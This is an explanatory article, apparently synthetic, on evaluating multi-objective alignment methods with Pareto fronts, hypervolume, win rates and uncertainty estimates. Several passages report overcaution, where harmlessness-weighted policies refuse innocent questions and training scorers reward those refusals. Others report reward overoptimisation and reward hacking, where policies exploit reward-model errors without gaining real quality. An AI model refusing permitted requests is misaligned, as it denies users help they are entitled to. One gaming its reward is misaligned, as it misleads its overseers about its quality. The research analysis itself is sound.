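# Reporting trade-offs among alignment objectives: Pareto fronts, hypervolume and win rates

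## Objectives, policies and what it means for one method to dominate another

Multi-objective alignment is the branch of language-model training that deals with conflicting goals. Developers want a model to be both helpful and harmless, but these goals conflict when a request is risky, because the most thorough answer is often the least safe. Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, give a mild example. They asked one model "What are some animals i can hunt for fun?" under three weightings of helpfulness and harmlessness. With all the weight on helpfulness, the model listed deer, ducks, geese and other game. With equal weights, it gave a similar list and added a reminder about local laws and licences. With all the weight on harmlessness, it declined to answer.

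People can reasonably disagree over which response is best, which makes it hard to say when one training method is better than another. A new method may make answers more helpful but slightly less safe, or it may do well only at the balance of helpfulness and safety that its inventors tested. An objective is one quality that developers train or test for, and in practice it is defined by whatever scores it. A policy is a language model with fixed weights (its internal parameters) and settings, seen as a rule for producing responses.

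### Training a model from preferences

Most of the methods build on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe as three steps. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained model on high-quality examples. The fine-tuned model then writes pairs of responses to a set of prompts, people mark the one they prefer in each pair, and the developers fit a reward model to those choices. A reward model is a network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number. A popular fitting rule, the Bradley–Terry model, turns the gap between two rewards into the probability that people prefer response 1 to response 2:

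$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_1 - r_2)}}$$

If two responses differ in reward by one point, the higher-reward response has a 73 per cent probability of being preferred. With a gap of two points, the probability is 88 per cent. The probability depends only on the gap, so a reward of 3.2 has no meaning by itself.

In the last step, reinforcement learning adjusts the policy π to maximise the average reward minus a penalty:

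$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

The KL divergence measures how far the policy's output distribution has moved from that of the starting model, π_ref, and β sets how heavily this movement is penalised. The penalty is needed because a reward model is accurate only on responses like those it was trained on, and an unpenalised policy can drift away from them or collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. The policy that solves the formula exactly multiplies the starting model's probability for each response by exp(r/β), then rescales. If one response scores a point higher than another, its odds relative to the other grow 2.7-fold at β = 1 and about 148-fold at β = 0.2.

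Rafailov and colleagues proposed direct preference optimisation (DPO), which pursues the same goal in fewer steps. They rearranged the exact solution to express the reward in terms of the policy, so developers can train the policy on the preference pairs with an ordinary classification loss. Training raises the probability of preferred responses relative to rejected ones, and β keeps its role. DPO does not produce a separate reward model, so plotting a DPO-trained policy usually requires a scorer from another source.

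### From one score to several

A single preference label hides conflicts between objectives. Zhong, Ma and colleagues (2024) point out in *Panacea* that two annotators may agree about which response is more helpful and which is more harmless, yet disagree about which is "better" because they weigh the two qualities differently. Scoring each objective separately avoids this problem. A policy's average scores on all the objectives form its objective vector, which is a point in a plane when there are two objectives.

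A preference vector assigns each objective a non-negative weight, with the weights summing to one. Linear scalarisation multiplies each score by its weight and adds the results. For example, a policy that scores 6 on helpfulness and 2 on harmlessness gets 0.25 × 6 + 0.75 × 2 = 3 under the preference vector (0.25, 0.75). To train for that preference, developers replace r in the RLHF formula with the weighted sum of rewards and leave the KL penalty unchanged. *Rewards-in-Context* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2024) treats this as the standard form of multi-objective RLHF.

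Besides weighting the objectives, one way to state a preference is to maximise a primary objective while keeping the others above chosen minimums, as *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization* (2025) proposes. In a synthetic test in that paper, policies that leaned toward a single weighting of the rewards missed large parts of the available trade-offs.

Settings other than the preference vector also change a policy's scores. These include β, the choice of checkpoint (a copy saved partway through training) and the decoding setting (the rule for choosing words from the model's probabilities). A method therefore produces a set of points rather than a single one. Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, plotted the checkpoints of single training runs and got several points from each run. An operating point is the setting at which someone reports a method. A sweep is a series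 of runs or evaluations that varies one setting to trace what else the method can reach. Lee and colleagues, for example, swept eleven preference vectors, from (0, 1) to (1, 0) in steps of 0.1.

### Seven ways of reaching many trade-offs

Seven methods turn up again and again in this literature, as proposals or as baselines.

- MORLHF (multi-objective RLHF) trains a separate policy on the weighted reward for every preference vector.
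- Rewarded Soups, from Rame and colleagues, trains one expert per objective from a shared starting model, then averages the experts' parameters in the proportions of the preference vector.
- Bone Soups also merges experts, but Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Bone Soups*, train each expert on a mixture of rewards with one reward in the lead.
- Rewards-in-Context (RiC), from Yang and colleagues, fine-tunes one model on prompts that carry the response's own reward scores, so that a user can later request particular scores.
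- Panacea, from Zhong and colleagues, trains one model and feeds the preference vector into its adapter layers (small trainable matrices added to a frozen network) as scaling factors.
- MO-ODPO, from Gupta, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Multi-Objective Preference Alignment with Online DPO*, writes the weights into the prompt and trains one model with DPO on freshly sampled pairs.
- MAESTRO, from Lee and colleagues, also writes the weights into the prompt ("Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful") and uses reinforcement learning, while steering training toward the preference vectors the current policy serves worst.

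Compute requirements explain much of this variety. In one of Lee and colleagues' harmless–helpful experiments, MORLHF needed eleven runs and 101.94 GPU hours, while Rewarded Soups needed 18.53 GPU hours and their own method, MAESTRO, needed 8.95.

Merging takes little compute because it assumes that a blend of two experts' parameters is about as good as a policy trained for the same balance of rewards. Rame and colleagues found support for this assumption across their tasks, but Xie and colleagues constructed a toy case where it fails, using two reward functions of two parameters, with peaks at (1, 1) and (3, −1). Averaging the peaks gives (2, 0), but the parameters that maximise the evenly weighted reward are (2, −0.6). The weighted reward is −3.5 at the merged point and −2.6 at the optimum. Averaging experts trained on 60/40 mixtures of the two rewards gives about (2, −0.58), which is close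 to the optimum.

### Dominance between two points

One point dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. In the toy case, the merged parameters (2, 0) score −2 on one reward and −5 on the other. Training directly for the preference vector (0.7, 0.3) would score about −1.96 and −4.13, which dominates the merged point, so nobody has a reason to choose the merged point, whatever their weights. If each of two points is better than the other on some objective, neither dominates and the two are incomparable.

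The Pareto front of a set consists of the points that no other point in the set dominates. Rame and colleagues note that the true front is unknown in real applications, since better data or a better algorithm could move it, and that it must be defined relative to a training procedure. The front in a published plot contains only the undominated points among those the researchers measured.

The points from a sweep also do not necessarily form a Pareto front. When Lee and colleagues swept preference vectors on a summarisation task, many of the resulting points were dominated by others. They attributed this to the two reward models scoring responses almost independently, which left little trade-off to trace.

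### Dominance between two sets

Comparing methods means comparing sets of points. This is harder than comparing individual points because, as *Performance Assessment of Multiobjective Optimizers* (Zitzler, Thiele and colleagues, 2003) explains, points in one set may dominate some members of the other and be incomparable with the rest. Under the definition suited to comparing methods, method A dominates method B only if, for every point in B's set, A's set has a point at least as good on every objective. Two identical sets satisfy this condition in both directions, so a claim of superiority also requires the sets to differ.

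Zitzler and colleagues call the basic test "weak dominance" and use "better" for weak dominance between sets that differ. They reserve "dominates" for a stricter relation, in which every point of B must be dominated, not just matched, by some point of A. *How to Evaluate Solutions in Pareto-based Search-Based Software Engineering?* (2020) notes that the strict version rules out any point that both sets share. That would be awkward here because the two ends of a Rewarded Soups sweep are the single-objective experts, and a MORLHF sweep that reuses those training runs has the same two ends. Neither method could then dominate the other in the strict sense.

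In this invented example, two methods are scored on two axes, and higher is better on both. Method A achieves (2, 6), (5, 5) and (6, 2). Method B achieves (1, 8), (4, 4) and (8, 1).

A's (5, 5) dominates B's (4, 4), but in the other eight pairings of a point from A with a point from B, neither point dominates. No point in A dominates B's (1, 8) or (8, 1), because A never scores above 6 on either objective. No point in B dominates A's (5, 5), because none scores at least 5 on both objectives, and none dominates (2, 6) or (6, 2) either. So neither set dominates the other, and the joint front contains all six points except (4, 4).

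The better method for a user depends on how they weight the objectives. With even weights, A's best score is 5 and B's is 4.5. With weights of (0.9, 0.1), B's point (8, 1) scores 7.3 and A's best score is 5.6. Although A looks better in the middle of the plot, it scores higher under linear scalarisation only in a narrow range, when the first weight is between about 0.43 and 0.57.

B's point (4, 4) is on B's own front, yet no weighted sum selects it. At even weights it scores 4, while either end of B's front scores 4.5. Linear scalarisation can miss a balanced policy in this way. Zhong and colleagues also train with the weighted Tchebycheff function, which scores a point by its largest weighted shortfall from an ideal corner. With the corner at (8, 8) and even weights, the largest shortfall is 2 for (4, 4) and 3.5 for the ends, so (4, 4) is selected.

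Most pairs of methods are likely to be incomparable. One set dominates another only if it covers every point in the other, so the dominating method has to reach at least as far as its rival on each objective. A method that is stronger than its rival in the middle of the front but falls short of it at the ends does not dominate. Dominance also becomes rarer as objectives are added. If two points had independent random scores, one would dominate the other half the time with two objectives, a quarter of the time with three, and once in 512 times with ten, the largest number Zhong and colleagues tried. Points along a real trade-off are comparable even less often, because a gain on one objective tends to bring a loss on another.

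Published claims of dominance are strong because, read literally, each is false if the winning method fails to cover even one baseline point. Gupta and colleagues write that MO-ODPO "Pareto-dominates existing baselines", and the abstract of *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization* contains a similar line. Lee and colleagues write that MAESTRO dominates RiC and Panacea across the whole range of preferences, but they call it only comparable to Bone Soups when the objectives are humour and helpfulness.

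### A plot, a number or a win rate

Researchers present such results in three ways, often side by side. One is a plot of the operating points, with a line joining those of each method. The lines for A and B would cross twice, with A ahead in the middle and B reaching further at both ends. Plots are easy to read with two objectives and harder with three.

The most common single-number summary of a set is hypervolume, the area or volume of score space that the set dominates, bounded by a fixed point with poor scores, called the reference point. Another is the mean inner product, the average weighted score a policy achieves over the requested preference vectors. These measures rank almost any two sets, even incomparable ones like A and B, so part of the ranking comes from the conventions of the measure.

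A win rate is the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers one method's response to the other's, usually with ties counting half. The judge may be a person or another language model, which is cheaper but has its own biases. Each method must be represented by one operating point, and the judge normally gives one overall verdict, which brings back the single label that Zhong and colleagues objected to. A judge who cares only about these two objectives should prefer A's (5, 5) to B's (4, 4), but the choice between A's (5, 5) and B's (8, 1) depends on how much the judge cares about the second objective.

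## Choosing the measure on each axis

An axis labelled "harmlessness" shows the output of one scorer. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, that scorer is a reward model built on GPT-2, a small, old language model. Their humour axis shows the output of a humour classifier, which they note favours brief, casual replies over long explanations. A policy could therefore score higher on humour by writing shorter answers without jokes. If another group plots "humour" with a different scorer, the two plots have different objectives under the same name, and readers cannot compare their fronts directly.

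Researchers can score responses with the reward model used in training, a reward model kept out of training, an LLM judge or human raters. These scorers differ in cost and in how much opportunity a method has had to adapt to them.

### The reward model used in training

Many papers use the training reward model because it is already available and can score thousands of responses with little compute. Li, Du and colleagues (2025) also rely mostly on reward-model scores in *Multi-objective Large Language Model Alignment with Hierarchical Experts*, adding GPT-4 win rates against the base model. Their method, HoE, combines single-objective experts through small routing layers trained to maximise a weighted reward. They write that its front "fully dominates" those of Rewarded Soups and of a method that mixes the experts' next-word probabilities, a claim that applies only to reward-model scores.

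A plot of training scores shows whether training raised the scores it targeted and whether they shift with the preference vector. That is a fair test of an optimisation algorithm. It cannot show that the responses are more helpful or safer, because training against a scorer inflates that scorer's scores.

An invented example shows the inflation. Suppose a reward model's score is the true quality of a response plus an independent error, each with a standard deviation of 1. If someone samples 16 responses and keeps the one with the highest score, its score is on average 2.5 points above that of a typical response, but its quality is only 1.25 points higher. The other 1.25 points are error, because selecting for high scores favors responses with positive errors as well as good ones. Reinforcement learning has the same effect, but more slowly.

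If every method's scores were inflated equally, the ranking would not change. But a method that raised true quality by 1.5 points without using this reward model would gain only 1.5 points on the plot, so it would appear one point worse than the 16-sample method despite producing better responses.

### Overoptimisation

In this example, true quality keeps rising as selection gets stronger, but more slowly than the score. With real policies, true quality can eventually fall. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) reports that optimising a fixed reward model almost always raises that model's score, while quality as people judge it improves for a time and then often declines. This is called overoptimisation.

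The standard experiment comes from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao et al., 2022). Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements needed, so Gao and colleagues used a fixed "gold" reward model instead of people to label the preference pairs for training smaller proxy reward models. They then optimised policies against the proxies and tracked the gold score. It first rose roughly with the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, then levelled off or fell. Larger proxies and more training data reduced this problem. Larger policies gained less from optimisation, and the gap between proxy and gold scores stayed about the same.

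The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that DPO and related methods degrade in a similar way at high KL divergence, even though DPO has no separate reward model. It adds that retraining the reward model on fresh human feedback slows the decline, but that each round brings a smaller gain. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), 200 steps of reinforcement learning were enough to overoptimise a proxy trained only on an expert model's numerical scores, and the proxy was overoptimised again after every update.

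A policy can exploit errors in the reward model even when its KL divergence from the starting model is low. Suppose the starting model gives a response with an erroneous score of 1,000 once in 10,000 attempts. A policy that gives it once in 100 attempts gains about 10 points on average, at a KL divergence of less than 0.05. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that if the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are not very rare, some policy can reach an arbitrarily high average score at a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero, with no gain in true quality. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, relaxing the KL penalty does raise true quality. Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models and found scores consistent with light tails, but they doubt that errors are independent of quality in practice.

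The amount of preference data also sets a limit. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the gold-model experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K, the true gain grew roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

By this formula, more data raises the ceiling on true gain only slowly, because of the logarithm. Going from 10,000 to 300,000 comparisons would raise it by about 17 per cent. Once K exceeds the limit set by the data, further optimisation can raise the plotted score without making the responses any better.

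### A reward model kept out of training

A held-out reward model can expose inflation if its errors differ from the training scorer's. In the 16-sample example, the gain measured by a second scorer with independent errors would average 1.25 points, which is the true gain. If the two scorers' errors had a correlation of 0.5, the measured gain would average about 1.9 points. Two reward models fitted to the same preference data are likely to share errors, so a paper should include details of what its held-out scorer was trained on.

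Lee and colleagues ran this check on MAESTRO and its rivals. They rescored each method's existing responses on the harmless–helpful task, using one new reward model per objective. MAESTRO still had the outermost front on both datasets, BeaverTails and HH-RLHF. RiC's front fell well inside those of the methods that use reinforcement learning. Lee and colleagues attribute this to RiC's training on target scores, which makes it more dependent than the other methods on the reward models that supplied those scores.

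The re-scoring is good evidence that MAESTRO's lead did not come entirely from its training scorers' errors. But the method's developers ran this test themselves, with scorers they chose, and they report the results only as plots, so a reader cannot work out how much of each lead disappeared. The contrast with RiC is also less dramatic than the word "collapse" suggests. Under the training scorers, RiC already had the lowest hypervolume on BeaverTails of the five methods in their results table, at 6.6 against 7.7 for Panacea and 10.6 for MAESTRO.

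The most useful finding was a fault in the training reward model. At preference vectors that favour harmlessness, policies trained on HH-RLHF refused innocent questions such as "What are some of the health benefits of yogurt?" The training reward model gave these refusals high harmlessness scores, but the held-out one gave them low scores, so the harmlessness-heavy half of every method's front got worse on both axes. Responses that had appeared to trade helpfulness for safety were mostly just unhelpful. Lee and colleagues consider BeaverTails the cleaner comparison because its prompts are harmful and refusing is correct.

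### An LLM judge

A judge works from written instructions, so a reader can see what "harmless" is supposed to mean. Tan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compromise*, print judge scores beside reward-model scores. Their method, Pareto-Lenient Consensus (PLC), tolerates a temporary loss on one objective during training if the others gain enough. They compared it with several baselines, including GAPO, which looks for updates that improve all objectives at once. DeepSeek-V3.2 rated responses to 500 test prompts from 0 to 10 on each objective. These are the average scores for the 8-billion-parameter models, with equal weights for the methods that balance both objectives:

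| Method | Helpfulness, reward model | Helpfulness, judge | Harmlessness, reward model | Harmlessness, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLC | 1.93 | 5.71 | 0.18 | 9.28 |
| GAPO | 1.72 | 5.18 | −0.33 | 8.87 |
| RiC | 1.42 | 4.41 | −0.10 | 8.56 |
| Rewarded Soups | −0.68 | 4.03 | −0.09 | 8.33 |
| Helpfulness only | 1.91 | 5.79 | −1.23 | 8.47 |
| Harmlessness only | −0.35 | 3.57 | 1.12 | 8.71 |

The paper appears to swap the names of the two single-objective models, since the model labelled as trained for helpfulness has the lowest helpfulness score from the judge. The table above corrects this. Several of the paper's reward-model averages also don't match the columns they summarise, although PLC has the highest average either way.

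The reward model and the judge rank the six methods similarly on helpfulness, putting 13 of the 15 pairs in the same order. On harmlessness they order only 9 of the 15 pairs the same way, when chance would give 7 or 8. The harmlessness-only model is first by a wide margin under the reward model but third under the judge, while GAPO moves from fifth to second.

The judge's instructions probably explain much of this. Under them, the judge must balance safety with helpfulness and score a wrongful refusal of a safe request in the 6–8 band. The reward model appears to be the same GPT-2 scorer that rewarded refusals in Lee and colleagues' experiments. When a user asked "Should I skip out paying my ticket?", the harmlessness-only model replied "What do you mean?", which contains nothing that a scorer measuring only harm would penalize.

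Neither scorer is simply the correct one. A harmlessness score that deducts points for refusals partly measures helpfulness, so it makes the two objectives look less opposed. Tan and colleagues give priority to the judge because they consider it closer to human judgement, but they report no human ratings to support this. They also used the judge only for selected preference settings, so the fronts in their plots are still based on reward-model scores. Judges can also be biased, for example towards longer answers, and different judges can score the same answer differently.

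### Human raters

Only human ratings directly support a claim that people find one method's responses more helpful, but they are rare in this literature because they are expensive. Gao and colleagues point out that estimating preference probabilities accurately takes many labels, especially when the differences are small. Measuring a win rate near 50 per cent to within two percentage points, at 95 per cent confidence, takes about 2,400 independent comparisons. Doing so for two objectives at each of eleven preference vectors would take about 53,000.

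A cheaper plan is to collect human ratings at a few operating points and use them to check the automatic scorers separately for each objective. In Tan and colleagues' table, agreement on helpfulness would have been a poor guide to agreement on harmlessness. The check is also useful before training. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* found that better proxy reward models generally had higher and more robust agreement with the expert's scores. Human raters need written instructions just as judges do. Without a rule for needless refusals, each rater will decide how to treat them, and the average rating will mix several definitions of harmlessness.

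### Checking that the objectives conflict

A front is worth plotting only if improving one objective lowers the score on the other. Lee and colleagues tested this with responses from the fine-tuned starting model, before any training on either objective. They scored each response with both reward models and counted how often the two models ranked a pair of responses in the same order. Unrelated reward models would agree on 50 per cent of pairs. Agreement near 100 per cent would mean the two axes measure almost the same thing, and agreement well below 50 per cent indicates conflict.

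| Dataset | Objectives | Pairs in the same order | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | Harmlessness, helpfulness | 26.1% | −0.657 |
| HH-RLHF | Harmlessness, helpfulness | 26.0% | −0.652 |
| BeaverTails | Humour, helpfulness | 35.6% | −0.431 |
| HH-RLHF | Humour, helpfulness | 38.3% | −0.351 |
| Reddit TL;DR | Summary quality, faithfulness | 43.6% | −0.191 |

The correlations give a rough estimate of how much improving one objective worsens the other. If the two scores follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ, the exact RLHF solution for one objective shifts the other by ρ standard deviations for every standard deviation gained. At ρ = −0.65, a policy trained only for harmlessness loses about 0.65 standard deviations of helpfulness for each standard deviation of harmlessness it gains. For summary quality and faithfulness, the loss is about 0.19.

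Two nearly independent objectives can still trade off, because the KL penalty limits how far a policy can move and the objectives compete for that movement. The more direct test is to train a policy for each objective and compare their scores on both. When Lee and colleagues replaced the summary scorer with another reward model that was also nearly independent of the faithfulness scorer, MORLHF's separately trained policies spread out only slightly and MAESTRO's collapsed onto a single point. A ranking of methods on such a pair means little. With the original summary scorer, MAESTRO had the highest hypervolume, at 1.478 against 1.470 for Bone Soups, but its hypervolume had a standard deviation of 0.111 across training runs.

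The agreement test takes little computation and fits in one line of a paper. It should compare responses to the same prompt. If both scorers give low marks to every response to a hostile prompt, pooling all prompts produces a positive correlation even when the scorers disagree about which response to a given prompt is better. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* gives a similar warning about raw correlations when one reward model systematically favours certain groups.

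A low agreement figure can also come from a faulty scorer. On HH-RLHF, some of the measured conflict between harmlessness and helpfulness may exist only because the training reward model scores refusals of innocent questions too highly. Repeating the test with the held-out scorers would show how much of the conflict comes from that error.

### Averages over prompts

Every point in these plots is an average over a set of test prompts, so its position depends on the prompts in the set. In this invented example, a cautious policy and an open one receive scores for helpfulness and harmlessness, in that order. The harmlessness scorer penalises needless refusals.

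| Policy | Innocent prompts | Harmful prompts | 90% innocent | 50% innocent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | (8, 8) | (5, 2) | (7.7, 7.4) | (6.5, 5.0) |
| Cautious | (4, 6) | (3, 9) | (3.9, 6.3) | (3.5, 7.5) |

The open policy dominates when 90 per cent of the prompts are innocent, but neither policy dominates when half are harmful. The result changes at about 78 per cent innocent prompts, even though both policies stay the same. Plotting the two groups of prompts separately would show that the open policy is better on innocent prompts but unsafe on harmful ones.

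An average can also hide rare, serious failures. In Tan and colleagues' table, the judge's average harmlessness scores are close, at 8.47 for the helpfulness-only model and 8.71 for the harmlessness-only model. But the standard deviations across responses are 2.78 and 1.66. On a scale that stops at 10, an average of 8.47 with a standard deviation of 2.78 requires some very low scores. For instance, one response in eight could score 1 while the rest average about 9.5. The judge's instructions reserve scores of 0 to 2 for severe violations, such as complying with a malicious request. The share of responses in that band would be more informative about safety than the 0.24 difference between the averages.

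Reading individual responses catches faults that averages don't show. PLC has the best average judge score in the table, but its sample answer to the question about the ticket begins "Yes, ticket costs are a common form of unfair or unnecessary taxation".

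## Plotting a Pareto front with its uncertainty

Once researchers have settled on scorers and test prompts, they can draw the front in five steps:

1. Fix the grid of preference vectors before looking at any results.
2. Evaluate the policy for every preference vector on the same prompts.
3. Plot all the resulting points.
4. Mark the dominated points, for example with hollow symbols, but leave them in.
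5. Draw the front as a staircase through the undominated points.

Fixing the grid in advance stops researchers from adding preference vectors where their own method does well. With steps of 0.1, a grid needs 11 vectors for two objectives, 66 for three and 286 for four, so grids get coarser as objectives are added. For three objectives, Lee and colleagues used 13 vectors, spread over the corners, edges and interior of the range.

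Testing methods on the same prompts removes noise that the methods share. Some prompts get low scores from every policy, and a method tested on more of them looks worse than it is. Suppose scores have a standard deviation of 2 across prompts, and researchers test two methods on 500 prompts each. The standard error of the difference between the two averages is 0.13 with separate prompts, and 0.06 with shared prompts if the methods' scores have a correlation of 0.8.

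Dominated points belong in the plot because deleting them makes a method look more dependable than it is. If the policy for (0.3, 0.7) is dominated, a user who wanted that balance would have got a better policy by asking for a different balance.

A two-dimensional plot leaves out at least one objective when there are three or more, so dominance has to be computed on all of them. *Beyond Scalar Leaderboards* (Shan, Ai and Ren, 2026) gives an example from a public arena, a website where people compare responses from two unnamed models and vote. On general, coding and maths prompts, Gemini 2.5 Pro is the only one of 35 models on the front. When instruction-following replaces general prompts, versions of ChatGPT-4o and Grok 3 are also on the front.

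### Staircases and straight lines

The staircase is the edge of the region that the measured points dominate, so at every point on it, some measured policy is at least as good on both objectives. Method A in the earlier invented example has the points (2, 6), (5, 5) and (6, 2). Its staircase has a height of 6 until the first score reaches 2, a height of 5 until the first score reaches 5, and a height of 2 until the first score reaches 6, where it ends.

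Straight lines between the points suggest policies that nobody has trained. The line from (2, 6) to (5, 5) passes through (3.5, 5.5), but no policy in A's set scores that well on both objectives. The lines can also reverse a comparison between methods. Method B has the points (1, 8), (4, 4) and (8, 1). Where the first score is 2.5, B's line is at 6.0 and A's is at 5.8, so B looks better. But a user who needs a first score of at least 2.5 can get a second score of 5 from A and only 4 from B.

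A straight line between two policies is legitimate if the method sends each prompt to one of them at random, because the average scores of such a mixture fall exactly on that line. The mixture behaves oddly, though. For example, an even mixture of a policy that always refuses and one that always answers refuses half of all requests at random. Researchers who intend such a mixture should say so. A policy made by merging parameters, as in Rewarded Soups, can instead land on either side of the line, so researchers have to measure its scores.

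### Uneven spacing and missing middles

Evenly spaced weights rarely give evenly spaced points. Lee and colleagues cite a 1997 paper by Das and Dennis on this problem, which is much older than language models. One common cause is a difference in scale between the rewards. Suppose the attainable front is a quarter of an ellipse, and the first reward runs from 0 to 10 while the second runs from 0 to 1. These are the points that maximise the weighted sum:

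| Weight on the first reward | First reward | Second reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 7.4 | 0.67 |
| 0.2 | 9.3 | 0.37 |
| 0.3 | 9.7 | 0.23 |
| 0.5 | 9.95 | 0.10 |
| 1.0 | 10.0 | 0.00 |

Nearly three quarters of the first reward's range contains no points, and the points for weights from 0.3 to 1.0 all fall within 0.3 of each other on that reward. Putting both rewards on the same scale before weighting them fixes this case. MO-ODPO rescales its rewards for a similar reason. It trains on which of two responses has the higher weighted score, and without rescaling, the reward that varies most would usually determine which one that is.

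A sharp corner in the front also makes many preference vectors select the same policy. For method A, the point (5, 5) has the highest weighted sum for every first weight between 0.25 and 0.75, so five of the eleven standard preference vectors would select it. Adding vectors to fill a gap is reasonable if every method gets them, since extra points can raise a method's hypervolume but never lower it.

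Some gaps will remain however many weights researchers try. *ParetoHqD* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains the geometry. Points with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line, and maximising the sum means sliding that line outward until it is about to leave the attainable region. If the front bulges outward, the last point the line touches can be anywhere along the front, depending on the line's slope. If the front curves inward (a concave front), the last point is always at one of the ends. A sweep of eleven weights then produces two clusters of points and an empty middle, even if good balanced policies exist. B's (4, 4), which no weighted sum selects, is a small example.

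Gu and colleagues avoid the problem by treating a preference as a direction. They draw a ray from the ideal corner, where every reward has its highest value in the training data, through a compromise point that depends on the preference vector. If both rewards run from 0 to 10, the vector (0.8, 0.2) gives a ray from (10, 10) through (8, 2). They then fine-tune a model on high-scoring responses near the ray. Rays also cross the inward-curving parts of a front, so the method can reach the middle.

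An empty middle in a plot based on linear weights may therefore mean either that the method cannot produce balanced policies or that the weights cannot select them. Training a few policies with the Tchebycheff function, or with a minimum score on one objective, would help to distinguish these cases. A dent in the front matters less to a user who accepts random mixing, because choosing at random between the policies at its two ends gives average scores on the straight line between them.

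### What smoothing does

Unlike straight lines between the points, a smooth curve can also shift the points that researchers measured. Two papers that plot reward against KL divergence show how much depends on how the plot is read. KL divergence should be low, so a policy in these plots is better if it has more reward at the same divergence, or the same reward at less divergence.

Brown, Wells and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularised Q-Learning*, compared their training algorithm, KLQ, with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm for RLHF. They trained one-billion-parameter models to summarise Reddit posts and to answer questions, varied the strength of the KL penalty, and measured each final policy on held-out prompts. They drew the curves with Gaussian smoothing, which replaces each value with an average of the values around it, weighted towards the nearest.

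Smoothing reduces the visible scatter, but it spreads each run's error to neighbouring points. Suppose each run's reward has independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the smoothed value is half the run's own reward plus a quarter of each neighbour's. The standard deviation falls to 0.06, but the errors of adjacent points now have a correlation of 0.67. One lucky run raises three adjacent points, which looks like a consistent advantage over a range of settings.

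Brown and colleagues write that the differences between the algorithms in their plot "mostly appear to be due to noise", and they take the dips in the curves as further evidence of noise. This makes sense, because a weaker penalty would never lower the reward if training found the exact solution of the RLHF formula every time. They also say that they lacked the resources for many repeats.

In *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*, He, Qu and colleagues (2026) draw a much stronger conclusion from the same kind of plot, writing that their method, DAR, "consistently dominates the Pareto frontier" on all three of their datasets. DAR penalises movement away from both the current policy and the starting model. They swept the penalty strength β for DAR and several baselines, fitted a parabola to each method's points, and drew a dashed line at the peak of DAR's curve.

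A parabola has only one bend, so it forces every method's results into a rise and a fall. Here is an invented case in which reward climbs and then levels off:

| KL divergence | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured reward | 0 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Fitted reward | 0.2 | 2.6 | 4.0 | 4.4 | 3.8 |

The fitted curve peaks at 4.4, higher than any policy scored, and then shows a decline that did not happen. A dashed line at the peak would make it look as if the method had achieved a reward of 4.4.

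The horizontal axis is a bigger problem for the dominance claim. For DAR, He and colleagues plot a weighted average of two divergences, one from the starting model (with weight α) and one from the current policy (with weight 1 − α). In one of their other experiments, α is 0.1. With that value, a policy with a divergence of 20 from the starting model and almost none from the current policy would appear at about 2. The same change would appear at 20 for a method that penalises only divergence from the starting model. DAR's apparently lower KL divergence could come partly from this difference in definition. Plotting every method's divergence from the starting model would show whether it does.

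DAR may still be the better method. Its win rate over the starting model on summarisation is 98 per cent, against 83 per cent for the best baseline, and that gap does not depend on how the curve is drawn. On harmlessness, though, the figures are 85.8 and 85.5 per cent, and He and colleagues call DAR only "competitive" on that dataset. Readers should judge dominance from the measured points. Researchers who want a curve to guide the eye can draw it faintly behind the points and state the formula or smoothing width.

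### Four sources of uncertainty

A plotted point would move if researchers repeated the experiment, for four separate reasons.

- **Training seed.** The seed is the number that fixes the random choices in training, such as the order of the data. A different seed gives a different policy.
- **Sampled responses.** The same policy can give different responses to the same prompt.
- **Prompts.** Another set of test prompts would be easier or harder.
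- **Scorer.** Another reward model or judge would give different scores.

For a single training run, the first three combine roughly as

$$\text{variance of the average} \approx \sigma_{\text{seed}}^2 + \frac{\sigma_{\text{prompt}}^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{response}}^2}{nk}$$

where n is the number of prompts and k is the number of responses per prompt. Averaging over several runs on the same prompts shrinks the seed and response terms but leaves the prompt term alone. With invented standard deviations of 0.05 for seeds, 1.5 for prompts and 1 for responses, the standard errors are:

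| Training runs | Prompts | Responses per prompt | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 1 | 0.095 |
| 1 | 500 | 4 | 0.087 |
| 1 | 2,000 | 1 | 0.064 |
| 5 | 500 | 1 | 0.073 |
| 5 | 2,000 | 1 | 0.042 |

Sampling more responses per prompt helps little here. More prompts help a lot at first, but with one training run the standard error cannot fall below 0.05. Nothing in the table reduces the scorer's error, which stays the same however much data it scores. The remedy is to redraw the plot with a different scorer.

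Seed noise also differs between methods, so researchers have to measure it separately for each. On Lee and colleagues' humour–helpful task, the standard deviation of hypervolume over five seeds was 0.09 for Panacea and 0.49 for RiC. In one of He and colleagues' summarisation experiments, the margin of error over three seeds was 5.8 percentage points for PPO and 0.6 for DAR.

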